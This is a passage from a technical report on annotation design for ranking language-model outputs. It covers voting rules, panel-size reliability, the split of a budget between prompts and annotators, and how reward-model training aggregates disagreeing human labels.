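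Small panels do much better if a few mistakes are acceptable. In the bell-curve example, majority votes in a panel of five get about 41 of the 45 pairs right on average, but rarely all 45. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2015), in *Aggregating Partial Rankings with Applications to Peer Grading*, found something similar in a simulation of students grading one another's work. Each student ranked eight assignments, and eight students ranked each assignment. The Borda count put more than 88% of pairs in the true order, even though the students varied widely in grading ability.

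### Average ranks

For average ranks, a formula from 1910 gives the reliability directly. Reliability, *R*, is the expected correlation between the results of two independent panels of the same size. The Spearman–Brown formula calculates it from the number of annotators and the mean correlation between two annotators, *r*:

$$R = \frac{mr}{1+(m-1)r}$$

The formula follows from splitting each annotator's rank for an output into a part that the whole pool shares and a part specific to that annotator. Averaging the ranks of *m* annotators keeps the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by *m*.

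In the bell-curve example, 73% agreement on pairs corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.64. The combined ranking of five annotators then has a reliability of 0.90. If the correlation is only 0.4, five annotators give a reliability of 0.77, and 14 are needed for 0.90.

| Annotators | *r* = 0.64 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
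| 10 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 14 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 36 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula by repeating a well-known annotation task twice, each time collecting 13 similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Single ratings from the two repetitions had a reliability of 0.574, from which the formula predicts 0.946 for averages of 13. The measured reliability was 0.940. The formula's predictions were also close when they used only two ratings per pair, so a project can use a small panel to estimate how reliable a large one would be. However, the task used ratings of separate items, so it doesn't directly test the formula on rankings of ten long answers.

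In the bell-curve example, two panels whose average ranks correlate at 0.90 still order about six of the 45 pairs differently. A reliability of 0.90 may be good enough for training data or for sorting good answers from bad ones, but it isn't good enough for publishing a list from first to tenth.

The formula also applies only to averages. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, so a project that uses them has to estimate their reliability by resampling.

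### Percentages in a population

Where tastes differ, a project may need percentages instead of a shared order. For a panel drawn at random from the population, the usual 95% margin of error is at most

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{m}}$$

Ten annotators give a margin of error of 31 points, and 25 give a margin of 20. Narrowing the margin to 10 points takes 96 people, and 5 points takes 384. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. On average, two panels differ from each other more than either differs from the population, so keeping them within 10 points of each other 95% of the time takes about 192 people in each.

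A panel of 96 annotators will detect a 60/40 split in the population only about half the time, although people often say that 96 is enough. The panel's margin of error is 10 points, the same as the gap between 60% and an even split. About half of all such panels will find less than 60% support, and their margins will include 50%.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number needed for a 90% chance of detection. If δ is the difference between the true share and one half, the number is about

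$$\frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

A 60/40 split requires 263 people, and a 55/45 split requires about 1,050. These counts include only people who choose a side, so a study that allows ties needs more.

Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In one example, 56% of 50 judgments favour one model, and the formula gives a required sample of 731 judgments. But the 95% margin on that pilot is about 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. At 70%, 66 judgments would be enough, while 51% would require more than 26,000. A pilot of this size can show that one output is far ahead, but it can't reliably establish how many judgments a close contest needs.

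Close contests are common enough to matter. Lee studied pairs of chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two chatbots. Among pairs for which users had picked a winner at least 200 times, 17.6% were split 60/40 or closer. Lee also points out that when a study finds no difference in such cases, it is often because the study was too small, and that reporting the two models as equally good is a mistake.

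### Which rule settles sooner

Theorists usually study this question with the Mallows model. Like the statistical case for the Kemeny rule, it assumes that there is one true order and that an annotator is equally likely to get any pair right. If an annotator's answers contain a cycle, the annotator starts again, which makes mistakes rarer on outputs far apart in the true order. With ten outputs and two annotators who agree on 73% of pairs on average, each annotator orders neighbouring outputs correctly 65% of the time and the best and worst outputs correctly 99% of the time.

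Pairwise majority vote then needs about 65 annotators for a 95% chance of recovering the full order. This is fewer than the 120 in the bell-curve example because the outputs are evenly spaced. The number grows slowly with the length of the list. With the same 65% accuracy on neighbours, 20 outputs need about 79 annotators and 100 outputs need about 110.

*When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) proves that, in the Mallows model, this slow growth holds for every rule that orders outputs by pairwise majority whenever those majorities are consistent with each other. Such rules include Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and the Kemeny rule. The number of rankings they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of outputs, and no rule can achieve slower growth. The Kemeny rule with random tie-breaking needs the fewest rankings of any rule.

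Counting first places does much worse, because the number of rankings it needs grows exponentially with the number of outputs. With ten outputs and 65% accuracy on neighbours, the ninth or tenth output comes first in only about one ranking in 200. In a panel of 65, usually no annotator will rank either of them first, so the count can't show which of the two is better.

For the Borda count, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the number of annotators needed grows at most slightly faster than the square of the number of outputs. This is an upper limit, so the true number may be much lower. Under the Mallows model, though, averaging is still at a disadvantage when two outputs are neighbours in the true order. Swapping them in an annotator's ranking adds or removes exactly one mistake, however many other outputs that annotator placed between them. An annotator who ranks A eight places above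 B is therefore no more likely to be right about that pair than one who ranks A just above B, but average rank gives the first annotator's opinion eight times the weight, which adds noise.

If annotators instead follow the Luce model from the discussion of cycles, with a bell-curve spread of quality, average rank does better, because comparisons with the other eight outputs then provide information about how good the fifth and sixth are. Average rank orders that pair correctly 95% of the time with about 55 annotators, while pairwise majority vote needs 65. This difference is small compared with the number of extra annotators needed to settle the full order rather than just the winner.

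Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, avoid choosing between such models by assuming only that comparisons are independent and that each pair has some fixed probability of going either way. They rank outputs by the number of individual comparisons each wins. They call this Copeland's method, but it counts individual judgments, not majorities, so this report calls it the Borda count, as does *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022).

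In Shah and Wainwright's analysis, an output's score is its chance of beating an output drawn at random from the list. If Δ is the difference between the scores of the last output that should make the top *k* and the first that shouldn't, finding the right top *k* takes a total number of comparisons proportional to

$$\frac{n \log n}{\Delta^2}$$

They also prove that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a full order, the smallest difference between any two neighbours replaces Δ. Two outputs half as far apart need four times as many comparisons. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) extends this kind of result from separate pairs to rankings of several outputs.

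The guarantee is too conservative for planning a panel. For the fifth and sixth outputs in the bell-curve example, it would require about 3,000 judgments of every pair, partly because it limits the chance of a wrong order to about one in ten trillion. It is useful in practice because it shows that the smallest difference in quality determines how many judgments are needed.

Their result also shows that averaging is slow when all pairs are equally hard and independent. Two outputs next to each other in the ranking then differ in expected Borda points only through their direct comparison, while comparisons with the other outputs add noise. The total number of comparisons needed for averaging grows with the cube of the number of outputs, apart from a logarithmic factor. For the ten outputs with 84% accuracy, averaging would need about 38 judgments of each pair, compared with 15 for majority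 vote.

The best rule for choosing only a winner depends on how noisy the annotators are. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, by Elkind and Shah, describes earlier proofs of this for the Mallows model with a fixed number of annotators. The output most likely to be the true best is always a Borda winner when annotators do barely better than chance, and always the Kemeny winner when they are nearly always right. Agreement of 73% lies between these extremes.

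There is less evidence from real people. Mao, Procaccia and Chen's *Social Choice for Human Computation* reports experiments on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk in which more complex voting rules significantly outperformed simple ones. Their *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* also reports that real voting errors can differ from what popular models predict, so a theorem about the Mallows model is a weak reason to choose a rule for a particular annotation project.

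When annotators have different tastes, the two rules may also settle on different winners. Suppose a population splits 60 to 40, like the five annotators in the earlier ten-output example, and the minority ranks A last. With a panel of five from this population, average rank puts B first 92% of the time, while majority vote puts A first 68% of the time. Average rank is more stable, but B is still the wrong answer if the goal is to find the output most people prefer.

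### Finding the number with a pilot

A pilot can replace most of these assumptions with data.

1. Choose the combining rule and the target before collecting anything. A target might be that two panels pick the same winner on 90% of prompts.
2. Pick a random sample of the prompts, and get rankings from twice as many annotators per prompt as the largest panel under consideration.
3. For each panel size *m*, draw two groups of *m* annotators with nobody in common. Combine each group's rankings, compare the results, and repeat this several hundred times for each prompt.
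4. Plot the average result against *m*, and choose the smallest panel that meets the target.

The two groups of annotators being compared must not overlap. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) defines stability as the expected Kendall's tau between the ranking from a full panel and the ranking from a random part of it. This is easy to calculate, but it counts the smaller group's judgments on both sides of the comparison. If everyone ranked at random, the average ranks from five of ten annotators would still correlate at about 0.71 with those from all ten. With a mean correlation of 0.4 between annotators, the overlapping comparison gives about 0.94, while two separate groups of five give 0.77. Only the second figure measures how well a new panel would reproduce the result.

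With 20 annotators in the pilot, two groups that share no members can have at most ten each. For average ranks, the Spearman–Brown formula can extend the curve to larger panels. Another option is to draw annotators with replacement, as Barbaro and Kurella did with voters. When Wong and Paritosh did this with 13 ratings per item, they got a reliability of 0.943, close to the 0.940 from real repetition. They note that the technique usually needs about 20 observations or more, and that their large number of items made up for having fewer.

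The measure on the vertical axis should match the target. If the target is a stable winner, the measure is the share of draws in which both groups rank the same output first. If the target is a set of percentages, it is the typical difference between the two groups' shares. Average tau can overstate stability because most pairs in a long list are easy to rank. Riley and colleagues found that it barely changed between good and bad study designs because it mostly reflected translation systems that were easy to tell apart.

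A stricter measure, stable ranking probability, is the chance that every statistically significant difference between systems in one study points the same way in a second study. The second study's differences don't have to be significant, because the probability was almost always near zero when this was required. A single reversal counts as failure, so the result depends mostly on the systems that are hard to separate. The measure works best when each study covers many prompts, since five rankings of one prompt's outputs will produce few significant differences.

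The length of the list also affects how strict a target correlation is. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) measured how many people were needed to rank text-to-speech systems in Indian languages, using more than 120,000 comparisons by over 1,900 people. Their target was a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all the data. A ranking of seven systems reached it with about 100 people, but a ranking of five needed about 200.

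A shorter list probably needs more people because swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation more, to 0.90 in a list of five but only to 0.96 in a list of seven. The same target therefore allows no swaps among five systems, one among seven, and four separate swaps of neighbours among ten outputs. The share of pairs in the same order is easier to interpret than the correlation.

The order of the systems also stabilized with fewer people than the scores did. With 100 people and seven systems, the confidence intervals were about 21 points wide on average, while the second and third systems were less than 6 points apart in the full data, so Anand and colleagues warn against relying on small differences. Their panel sizes don't directly apply to text outputs for a single prompt, because each person judged many sentences and saw only some of the comparisons.

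A pilot can also compare rules for combining rankings. Bonagiri and colleagues studied human judgments of six language models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of test questions. They found that majority vote gave the least stable ranking of the models, while the most stable came from a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and gives partial credit to disputed answers. When a majority vote is decided by one vote, a single annotator can change the result, but this affects the ranking of the models only if their scores are close.

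The new method didn't show the same advantage on the other datasets. Majority vote was already perfectly stable on two of them, but each compared only two systems, so there was only one pair to rank. On a small medical dataset, majority vote varied slightly less than the new method. Estimating reliability takes a lot of data on each annotator, which a small pilot may not have.

Resampling the same people hundreds of times doesn't add people or prompts. If two panels agree on the winner for 90% of 30 prompts, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Adding annotators a few at a time and stopping as soon as agreement reaches the target is also risky, because it may have reached the target by chance. It is safer to choose the panel size from the pilot and then check it with two new panels on new prompts.

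### Why more annotators don't cure shared bias

All these calculations assume that annotators' mistakes are independent. If they aren't, a larger panel can be more likely to make the same mistake. Suppose one output is accurate and the other is wrong but longer, and 70% of the annotators in the pool prefer the longer one. A panel of five chooses the wrong output 84% of the time, a panel of 15 95% of the time, and a panel of 51 almost always. These probabilities are the same as those for choosing the better of the top two outputs, because the result of a vote depends on how many annotators prefer each output, not on whether they are right.

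Weaker dependence also limits what extra annotators can do. If any two annotators' errors have a correlation of *c*, then *m* annotators reduce the error in an average only as much as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent annotators would. With a correlation of 0.1, a panel of 15 is worth about six independent people, and no panel is worth more than ten. Such correlations can come from the same training, the same unclear instruction or contact between annotators. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, point out that assuming independent votes is unrealistic when voters influence one another.

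Splitting the panel won't reveal a bias that the annotators share. A shared bias raises the correlation between annotators, which increases the reliability calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula. Methods that weight annotators by reliability can make the problem worse, because they judge each person largely by agreement with the others. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes independent errors and that a more stable ranking isn't necessarily a fair one.

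OpenAI had a similar problem on an earlier project, where annotators gave high ratings to summaries that researchers considered fairly poor, according to Stiennon and colleagues. Adding more annotators with the same idea of quality would have given the same result with greater confidence. On the next project, the researchers worked more closely with the annotators and kept comparing the annotators' choices with their own.

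They also checked whether people were just rewarding length, since their models had learned to write longer summaries. After they controlled for length, the share of people who preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones fell by about five points, to about 65% for the larger model. Whether those five points reflect bias depends on how much a reader values the extra detail. Having experts, or people recruited in a different way, judge some of the same outputs can help answer this, but enlarging the panel can't.

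## More annotators per prompt or more prompts

A project with a budget for 1,000 judgments can have one person judge each of 1,000 prompts, ten people judge each of 100 prompts, or 100 people judge each of ten prompts. The best split depends on what the project will calculate from the judgments.

### Why one judgment per prompt is best for an overall average

Suppose a project wants to know how often people prefer model X's output to model Y's, across all the prompts that users might write. Its estimate is uncertain because it tests only some prompts and asks only some people. Each contributes to the variance of the average:

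$$\text{variance} = \frac{V_{\text{prompts}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{annotators}}}{N\,m}$$

*V*<sub>prompts</sub> is how much the share of people who prefer X varies from prompt to prompt, and *V*<sub>annotators</sub> is how much people's judgments vary within a prompt.

For example, X's output might be better on 57% of prompts, with 84% of people preferring the better output on each prompt. This gives the usual 73% agreement. About 55% of all judgments then favour X, and *V*<sub>prompts</sub> is 0.113 while *V*<sub>annotators</sub> is 0.134.

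| Prompts | Annotators per prompt | Margin of error for the overall share | Widest margin of error for one prompt's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.1 points | no estimate |
| 200 | 5 | 5.2 points | 44 points |
| 100 | 10 | 7.0 points | 31 points |
| 40 | 25 | 10.7 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 100 | 21 points | 10 points |

Every row has 1,000 judgments, so the variance from annotators is the same in each. The variance from prompts shrinks as the number of prompts grows, so using one annotator per prompt gives the most precise average.

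But a single judgment is weak evidence of which output is better for a given prompt. With one annotator on each of 1,000 prompts, about 160 judgments favour the worse output, and nobody can tell which ones. With five annotators on each of 200 prompts, the majority is wrong on only about six prompts.

The calculation assumes that new prompts cost nothing. If they do have a cost, the best number of annotators for an overall average is

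$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a prompt}}{\text{cost of a judgment}} \times \frac{V_{\text{annotators}}}{V_{\text{prompts}}}}$$

In the example, the best number is still one annotator per prompt if a prompt costs as much as a judgment. It rises to three or four if a prompt costs ten times as much, perhaps because a specialist has to write it.

Choosing the better of two reward models is a similar problem. A tester counts how often each model gives the higher score to the output that people prefer. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two models that choose between two answers, if the budget is large enough. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that this also holds for small budgets, and they found no exception among more than four billion combinations of settings.

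For example, suppose one reward model is 5 points more accurate than another and each human label is right 84% of the time. With one label per item, wrong labels shrink the measured gap to 3.4 points. A majority vote of three labels is right 93% of the time, which raises the measured gap by 27%, to 4.3 points. But the same budget then covers only a third as many items, which makes the random error 73% larger.

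Dorner and Hardt list some exceptions. One is a test set whose wrong labels tend to favour the worse model, which can happen if that model trained on part of the test set. Another is a project that needs to know how accurate a model is, not just which model is better. A reward model that is right 90% of the time would appear to be right only 77% of the time if 16% of the labels were wrong.

Many projects save their repeated labels for testing, which is the opposite of what the theorem supports. *ResponseRank*, for example, trained on one of MultiPref's four judgments per pair but tested against the majority of all four. Single judgments on four times as many pairs would have cost the same and been more useful for deciding which of two reward models is better.

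### The simulations in *Forest vs Tree*

Some measures need a good estimate for each item before averaging. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to find the best split between the number of items and the number of annotators per item for four measures. In these tests, people and models answer the same question, such as whether a comment is toxic, and the model whose answers are closer to people's counts as better.

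The simulation has five steps.

1. For each item, draw the share of people who would give each answer, from a distribution that matches a real dataset.
2. Draw *m* human answers from those shares.
3. Draw *m* answers for model A from the same shares, so that A imitates the population perfectly.
4. Mix the shares with random noise and draw *m* answers for model B from the result.
5. Score both models against the human answers, repeat this 1,000 times, and compare the difference in scores with the difference that appears when A's and B's answers are shuffled together.

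A is always the better model, so the simulation shows how many human answers a tester needs to detect this at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 human answers and panels from 1 to 500 people. They scored the models in four ways:

- **Plurality accuracy** is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches people's most common answer.
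- **Total variation** is the difference between the model's and people's shares for each answer, added up and averaged over items.
- **Wins** is the number of items on which one model has a lower total variation than the other.
- **KL divergence** also compares shares, but the penalty is largest when a model rarely gives an answer that many people give.

The table shows the lowest budget needed to detect the difference when noise made up 30% of the mix for model B. The number in brackets is the panel size that gave the clearest result at that budget.

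| Dataset | Contents | Plurality accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 107,620 comments, 17,280 annotators | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (200) |
| DICES | 350 chatbot conversations, 123 annotators | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (20) | 1,000 (300) |
| D3code | 4,554 items, 4,309 annotators in 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (100) |
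| JobsQ1 | 2,000 tweets about jobs, 5 annotators each | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) | 250 (1) |
| JobsQ3 | the same tweets, with a different question | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (80) | 500 (500) |

For every dataset, 1,000 judgments or fewer were enough on at least one measure. Pandita and colleagues write that the lowest budget was almost always achieved with more than ten annotators per item. This holds for total variation on all five datasets, but for plurality accuracy, one or two annotators were best on four of the five.

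In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the one to five annotators commonly used are often too few, and that more than ten are often needed. They also say that adding items helps more than adding annotators when the goal is to match the majority's answer.

### Why the measure determines the best split

Suppose 70% of people consider a reply safe. Model A calls it safe 70% of the time, and model B 60% of the time. With one human answer and one answer from each model, A matches the human 58% of the time and B 54% of the time. The 4-point gap is small, but with one human answer per item, a budget of 1,000 human answers covers 1,000 items like this one.

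With 100 answers per item from people and from each model, "safe" is almost always the most common answer for all three. Both models then count as right, so the gap between their scores nearly disappears, and the budget covers only ten items. Plurality accuracy therefore works better with more items.

Total variation uses the shares themselves. With one answer per item, every share is either 0 or 100%, so it gives the same information as accuracy. With 100 answers, the estimated shares are usually within about five points of the true 70% and 60%, so a single item often shows the difference between the models.

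The simulations show the same pattern. With 2,500 human answers modelled on the Toxicity data, plurality accuracy put A ahead in 86% of runs with one annotator per item, 65% with ten and 41% with a hundred. Total variation put A ahead in 86% of runs with one annotator, 77% with ten, 82% with a hundred and 87% with 250. With total variation, 250 annotators per item did only slightly better than one annotator on each of 2,500 items, and panels of 5 to 25 did worst.

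Larger panels were also better for detecting a difference than for measuring its size. On the Toxicity data, 120 annotators per item gave the clearest evidence that total variation differed between the models, but five per item gave the narrowest confidence interval for the difference.

The best panels in these simulations are so large that they leave very few items. For total variation, the lowest budgets covered between one and eight items. A test that small works in the simulator because model B has noise on every item, so any item can reveal that B is worse. Real models are better on some prompts and worse on others, so eight prompts could easily favour the wrong one. The simulations are good evidence that some measures need large panels, but not that a handful of prompts is enough. The researchers also say they couldn't afford to collect new data to check their results.

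### Why five to ten ratings can be too few

The same four researchers found an even stronger case for large panels when people rate items on a scale. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026), they modelled seven datasets, including ratings of toxic comments, product reviews and abusive messages to chatbots. Their main measure was mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's and people's mean ratings of an item.

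Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and ratings of the same item have a standard deviation of 0.2. Model A's ratings are right on average, and model B's are off by 0.05. With five ratings per item from people and from each model, chance alone gives A an average error of 0.10, while B's is 0.11. Adding items doesn't lower A's average error, because random errors in either direction add to it instead of canceling out.

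With 100 ratings per item, model A's average error is 0.02 and model B's is 0.05. The gap between them is more than three times as large as with five ratings per item. The random error in that gap is less than 50% larger, even though the same budget covers only a twentieth as many items.

In simulations, Homan and colleagues needed at least 25 raters per item to detect a difference in mean absolute error, even with 1,000 items. When they shifted model B's mean ratings by up to 0.1, the lowest successful budget ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 ratings, and 100 ratings per item worked best on six of the seven datasets. On the remaining dataset, comments labelled for hate speech, ten ratings per item worked best.

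Detecting a larger difference between models takes far fewer ratings. For the Toxicity data, the budget was 10,000 ratings when the largest possible shift was 0.05, 2,000 when it was 0.1, and 500 when it was 0.2.

Homan and colleagues say that counting wins works better with more items, because small changes in the ratings often don't change which model is closer. But for a shift of up to 0.1, their results for wins also favour 100 ratings per item on six of the seven datasets, so the best balance between items and ratings evidently depends on more than the choice of measure.

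### When the same people judge many prompts

These calculations treat each judgment as if it came from a new person. In practice, most annotators judge many prompts, and someone who is strict about one is usually strict about the next. If a person's general leaning towards model X varies as well, the variance of an overall average has another part:

$$\frac{V_{\text{people}}}{\text{number of different people}}$$

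Adding prompts doesn't reduce the error that comes from using a small group of annotators. If people's general leanings have a standard deviation of 10 points, a project that uses the same ten people throughout has a margin of error of at least 6 points, however many prompts they judge. With 40 people the minimum is about 3 points, and with 100 it is about 2. The best design for estimating an overall average therefore has many prompts with one judgment each, from many different people.

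Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters by resampling real judgments from DICES, an unusual dataset in which all 123 annotators judged all 350 conversations. They drew either a new set of annotators for each conversation or one set for all the conversations. The second method preserves each person's habits.

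At a budget of 1,000 annotations, 40 annotators per conversation gave the clearest result for mean absolute error when each conversation had a new set of annotators. When all conversations shared one set, the best number rose to 100, and the evidence for a difference was weaker. The best number may be higher still, because the researchers tested no more than 100 annotators. Using 100 annotators also leaves only ten conversations within the budget, which is a poor basis for comparing real models.

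The Toxicity comments came in batches of 20, and the same people judged every comment in a batch. Accounting for this raised the best number of annotators for mean absolute error from 9 to 20 and the necessary budget from 500 to 1,000. For plurality accuracy, one annotator was still best, but the necessary budget rose from 500 to 2,500.

The exact numbers for Toxicity are doubtful because each comment had only five annotators, so a simulated panel of 20 repeats the same five people's answers. When the researchers cut DICES to five annotators, its results became similar to Toxicity's, which suggests that the small original panel partly explains Toxicity's lower numbers.

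*Forest vs Tree*, the study of ratings, and this study come from the same four researchers and use closely related simulators, so together they are less convincing than three independent studies would be.

### What carries over to rankings of ten outputs

Annotators in these studies chose a category or gave a rating rather than ranking outputs, and the researchers compared models with people on the same task. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their method to generated text by modelling the ratings that each model's outputs receive. This would need a different measure, because there would be no human answers to compare the models with.

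The budgets and panel sizes for yes-or-no labels don't apply to rankings, because a ranking of ten outputs contains many linked comparisons and takes much longer to produce. Whether to add annotators or prompts still depends on the measure, because of how each measure uses the judgments.

To estimate each model's average rank over all prompts, a project should spend its money on more prompts. It needs several annotators per prompt to pick the best output for each prompt, estimate what share of people prefer each output, or compare another ranking with the panel's combined ranking. How many it needs depends on how stable the result for a single prompt must be.

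Asking people only for their favourite of ten outputs is closer to the simulations, because each answer is one of ten categories. In *Forest vs Tree*, plurality accuracy required more annotators when there were more categories. For simulated data in which one answer was more common than the rest, the best number of annotators was 1 with two categories, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. With many categories, a few annotators can all choose different ones, which leaves no most common answer.

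A project can also combine the two designs. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample, to find unclear instructions and learn how much people disagree. In the example with models X and Y, having 20 people judge each of ten prompts would use 200 of the 1,000 judgments. Single judgments on 800 other prompts would give a margin of error of 3.4 points for the overall share, compared with 3.1 points for single judgments on 1,000 prompts.

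### Repeated labels or new prompts for training

The most useful experiment for reward models would keep the total number of human judgments fixed and compare using more annotators per prompt with using more prompts, but nobody seems to have published one. Related experiments provide evidence for each option.

*Clean or Annotate* (2021) made this comparison for other language tasks. With a budget of 12,000 labels, it tested labelling 12,000 examples once against labelling 4,000 examples three times and taking the majority label. Dorner and Hardt cite the study as evidence that, with realistic amounts of error, more examples are better than repeated labels for training modern language models.

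Reward models also tolerate many wrong labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed some of the preferences in several datasets, and accuracy hardly changed until 30 to 40% were reversed. If 84% of people prefer A to B and 30% of the labels are then reversed at random, 64% of the labels still favour A. The reward model can learn the right order from enough examples, although the preference looks weaker than it is. At the usual level of agreement, about 16% of single labels are wrong, well below the 30 to 40% at which accuracy dropped.

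This result favours single labels on more prompts, but only if the errors are random, since neither design removes a bias that annotators share.

Repeated labels become more valuable as errors become more common. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that as errors increased, relabelling old examples became more important relative to adding new ones. Dorner and Hardt also cite older experiments with decision trees, a simpler kind of model, in which repeated labels did better when labels were very noisy. Repeated labels may also be more valuable for reward models on difficult comparisons, where annotators agree little more than half the time.

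Adding data doesn't always help. When Liu and colleagues developed Skywork-Reward-V2, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to a small starting set hardly improved the reward model, while adding filtered pairs improved it steadily. But the filtering relied mostly on language models, so this result supports getting better labels, not specifically getting several human labels per pair.

Repeated labelling can be expensive. *HelpSteer2* excluded about half of the annotations it collected. If it kept three per output, it collected about 128,000 annotations for 10,681 prompts with two outputs each. With one annotation per output, the same number could have covered about 64,000 prompts.

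The companion dataset *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used three to five annotators per pair. A reward model trained with it scored 94.1 on the reward model benchmark RewardBench, the best score as of October 1, 2024. Repeated labels can evidently produce a very good reward model, but the developers didn't compare them with single labels on more prompts.

Some projects pay for repeated labels so they can keep only the pairs on which people agree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using comparisons of summaries from OpenAI's earlier project. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, chosen for high agreement, low agreement, a range of agreement levels, or at random.

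The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. The models' scores were also compared with experts' ratings of other summaries. The model trained on randomly selected pairs, which don't require repeated labels, matched those ratings more closely than the model trained on high-agreement pairs on coherence, fluency and relevance, and less closely only on factual consistency. When everyone agrees on a pair, the two summaries often differ in obvious ways, so a model may learn little from them. The experiment gives no reason to pay for repeated labels just to remove every disputed pair, although removing the most disputed ones may help.

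The case for repeated labels is stronger if the model has to learn how opinion is divided. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 human labels for whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained models on the share of annotators who chose each answer, varying the number of annotators, and compared them with models trained only on the majority's answer.

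| Annotators per item | Share of the improvement in matching people's answers | Share of the improvement in identifying disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The percentages show how much of the improvement from 100 annotators a smaller panel achieved. Ten annotators were nearly enough to match the overall shares, but identifying which items people disagreed about took 20 to 50. Even 100 annotators did not clearly improve predictions of the majority's answer, which were 77.8% accurate with the full shares and 76.9% accurate without them. Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so larger panels cost more, and describes the best way to split a fixed budget between items and annotators as an open question.

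A project can also spend its budget on more outputs for each prompt. In simulations for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), doing this with the same number of comparisons made a reward model's test accuracy a better predictor of how well it chose the best of several outputs. But the benefit shrank quickly as the number of outputs grew, and was not significant when the reward model was used to train a language model. Ranking many outputs per prompt is therefore not an obvious substitute for adding prompts.

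Prompts also don't all need the same number of annotators. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposes spreading labels unevenly, with one label for some examples, several for others and none for the rest. A simple version for pairs of outputs is to ask two people and add a third only if they disagree. This always gives the same result as a majority vote of three, because the third vote can't change the outcome once the first two agree. If the first two agree 73% of the time, this takes an average of 2.27 judgments per pair instead of 3, so the same budget covers about a third more prompts.

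## What reward-model training does with disagreeing labels

When several people compare the same two outputs and disagree, a developer can include each judgment in the training data or first replace them all with the majority's choice. This decision determines which voting rule the reward model follows. Under ideal conditions, the model follows the Borda count if it is trained on the separate judgments and the Copeland rule if it is trained on the majority labels.

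### How the training loss combines votes

Suppose three of five annotators prefer A to B, and all five judgments enter the training data. The Bradley–Terry penalty is then lowest when the model scores A 0.41 points above B, which gives A a 60% chance of winning. A wider gap would lower the penalty on the three judgments for A but raise it by more on the other two.

If the developer keeps only the majority label, no judgments for B remain to limit the gap between the two scores. Widening the gap always lowers the penalty, so it grows until training stops or an added penalty on large scores limits it.

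Both methods put A first, but the size of the gap matters in the next stage, when the developer trains the language model to write high-scoring outputs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of that stage as

$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{\beta r}$$

where *r* is the output's score and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the model used to write A and B equally often, a gap of 0.41 with β = 1 makes it write A 60% of the time, the same as A's share of the votes. With β = 5 it writes A 88% of the time. With majority labels the gap is larger to begin with, so B may nearly disappear.

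### Separate labels and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on everyone's separate judgments orders outputs by their Borda count. The theorem holds when every pair of outputs is equally likely to be compared, the model can give each output any score, and there are enough judgments for the percentages in the data to match those in the population. Halpern and colleagues trace the theorem's central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

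That equation describes the scores at which the penalty is lowest. If *p*<sub>ik</sub> is the share of people who prefer output *i* to output *k*, then for every output *i*

$$\sum_{k \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_k) = \sum_{k \neq i} p_{ik}$$

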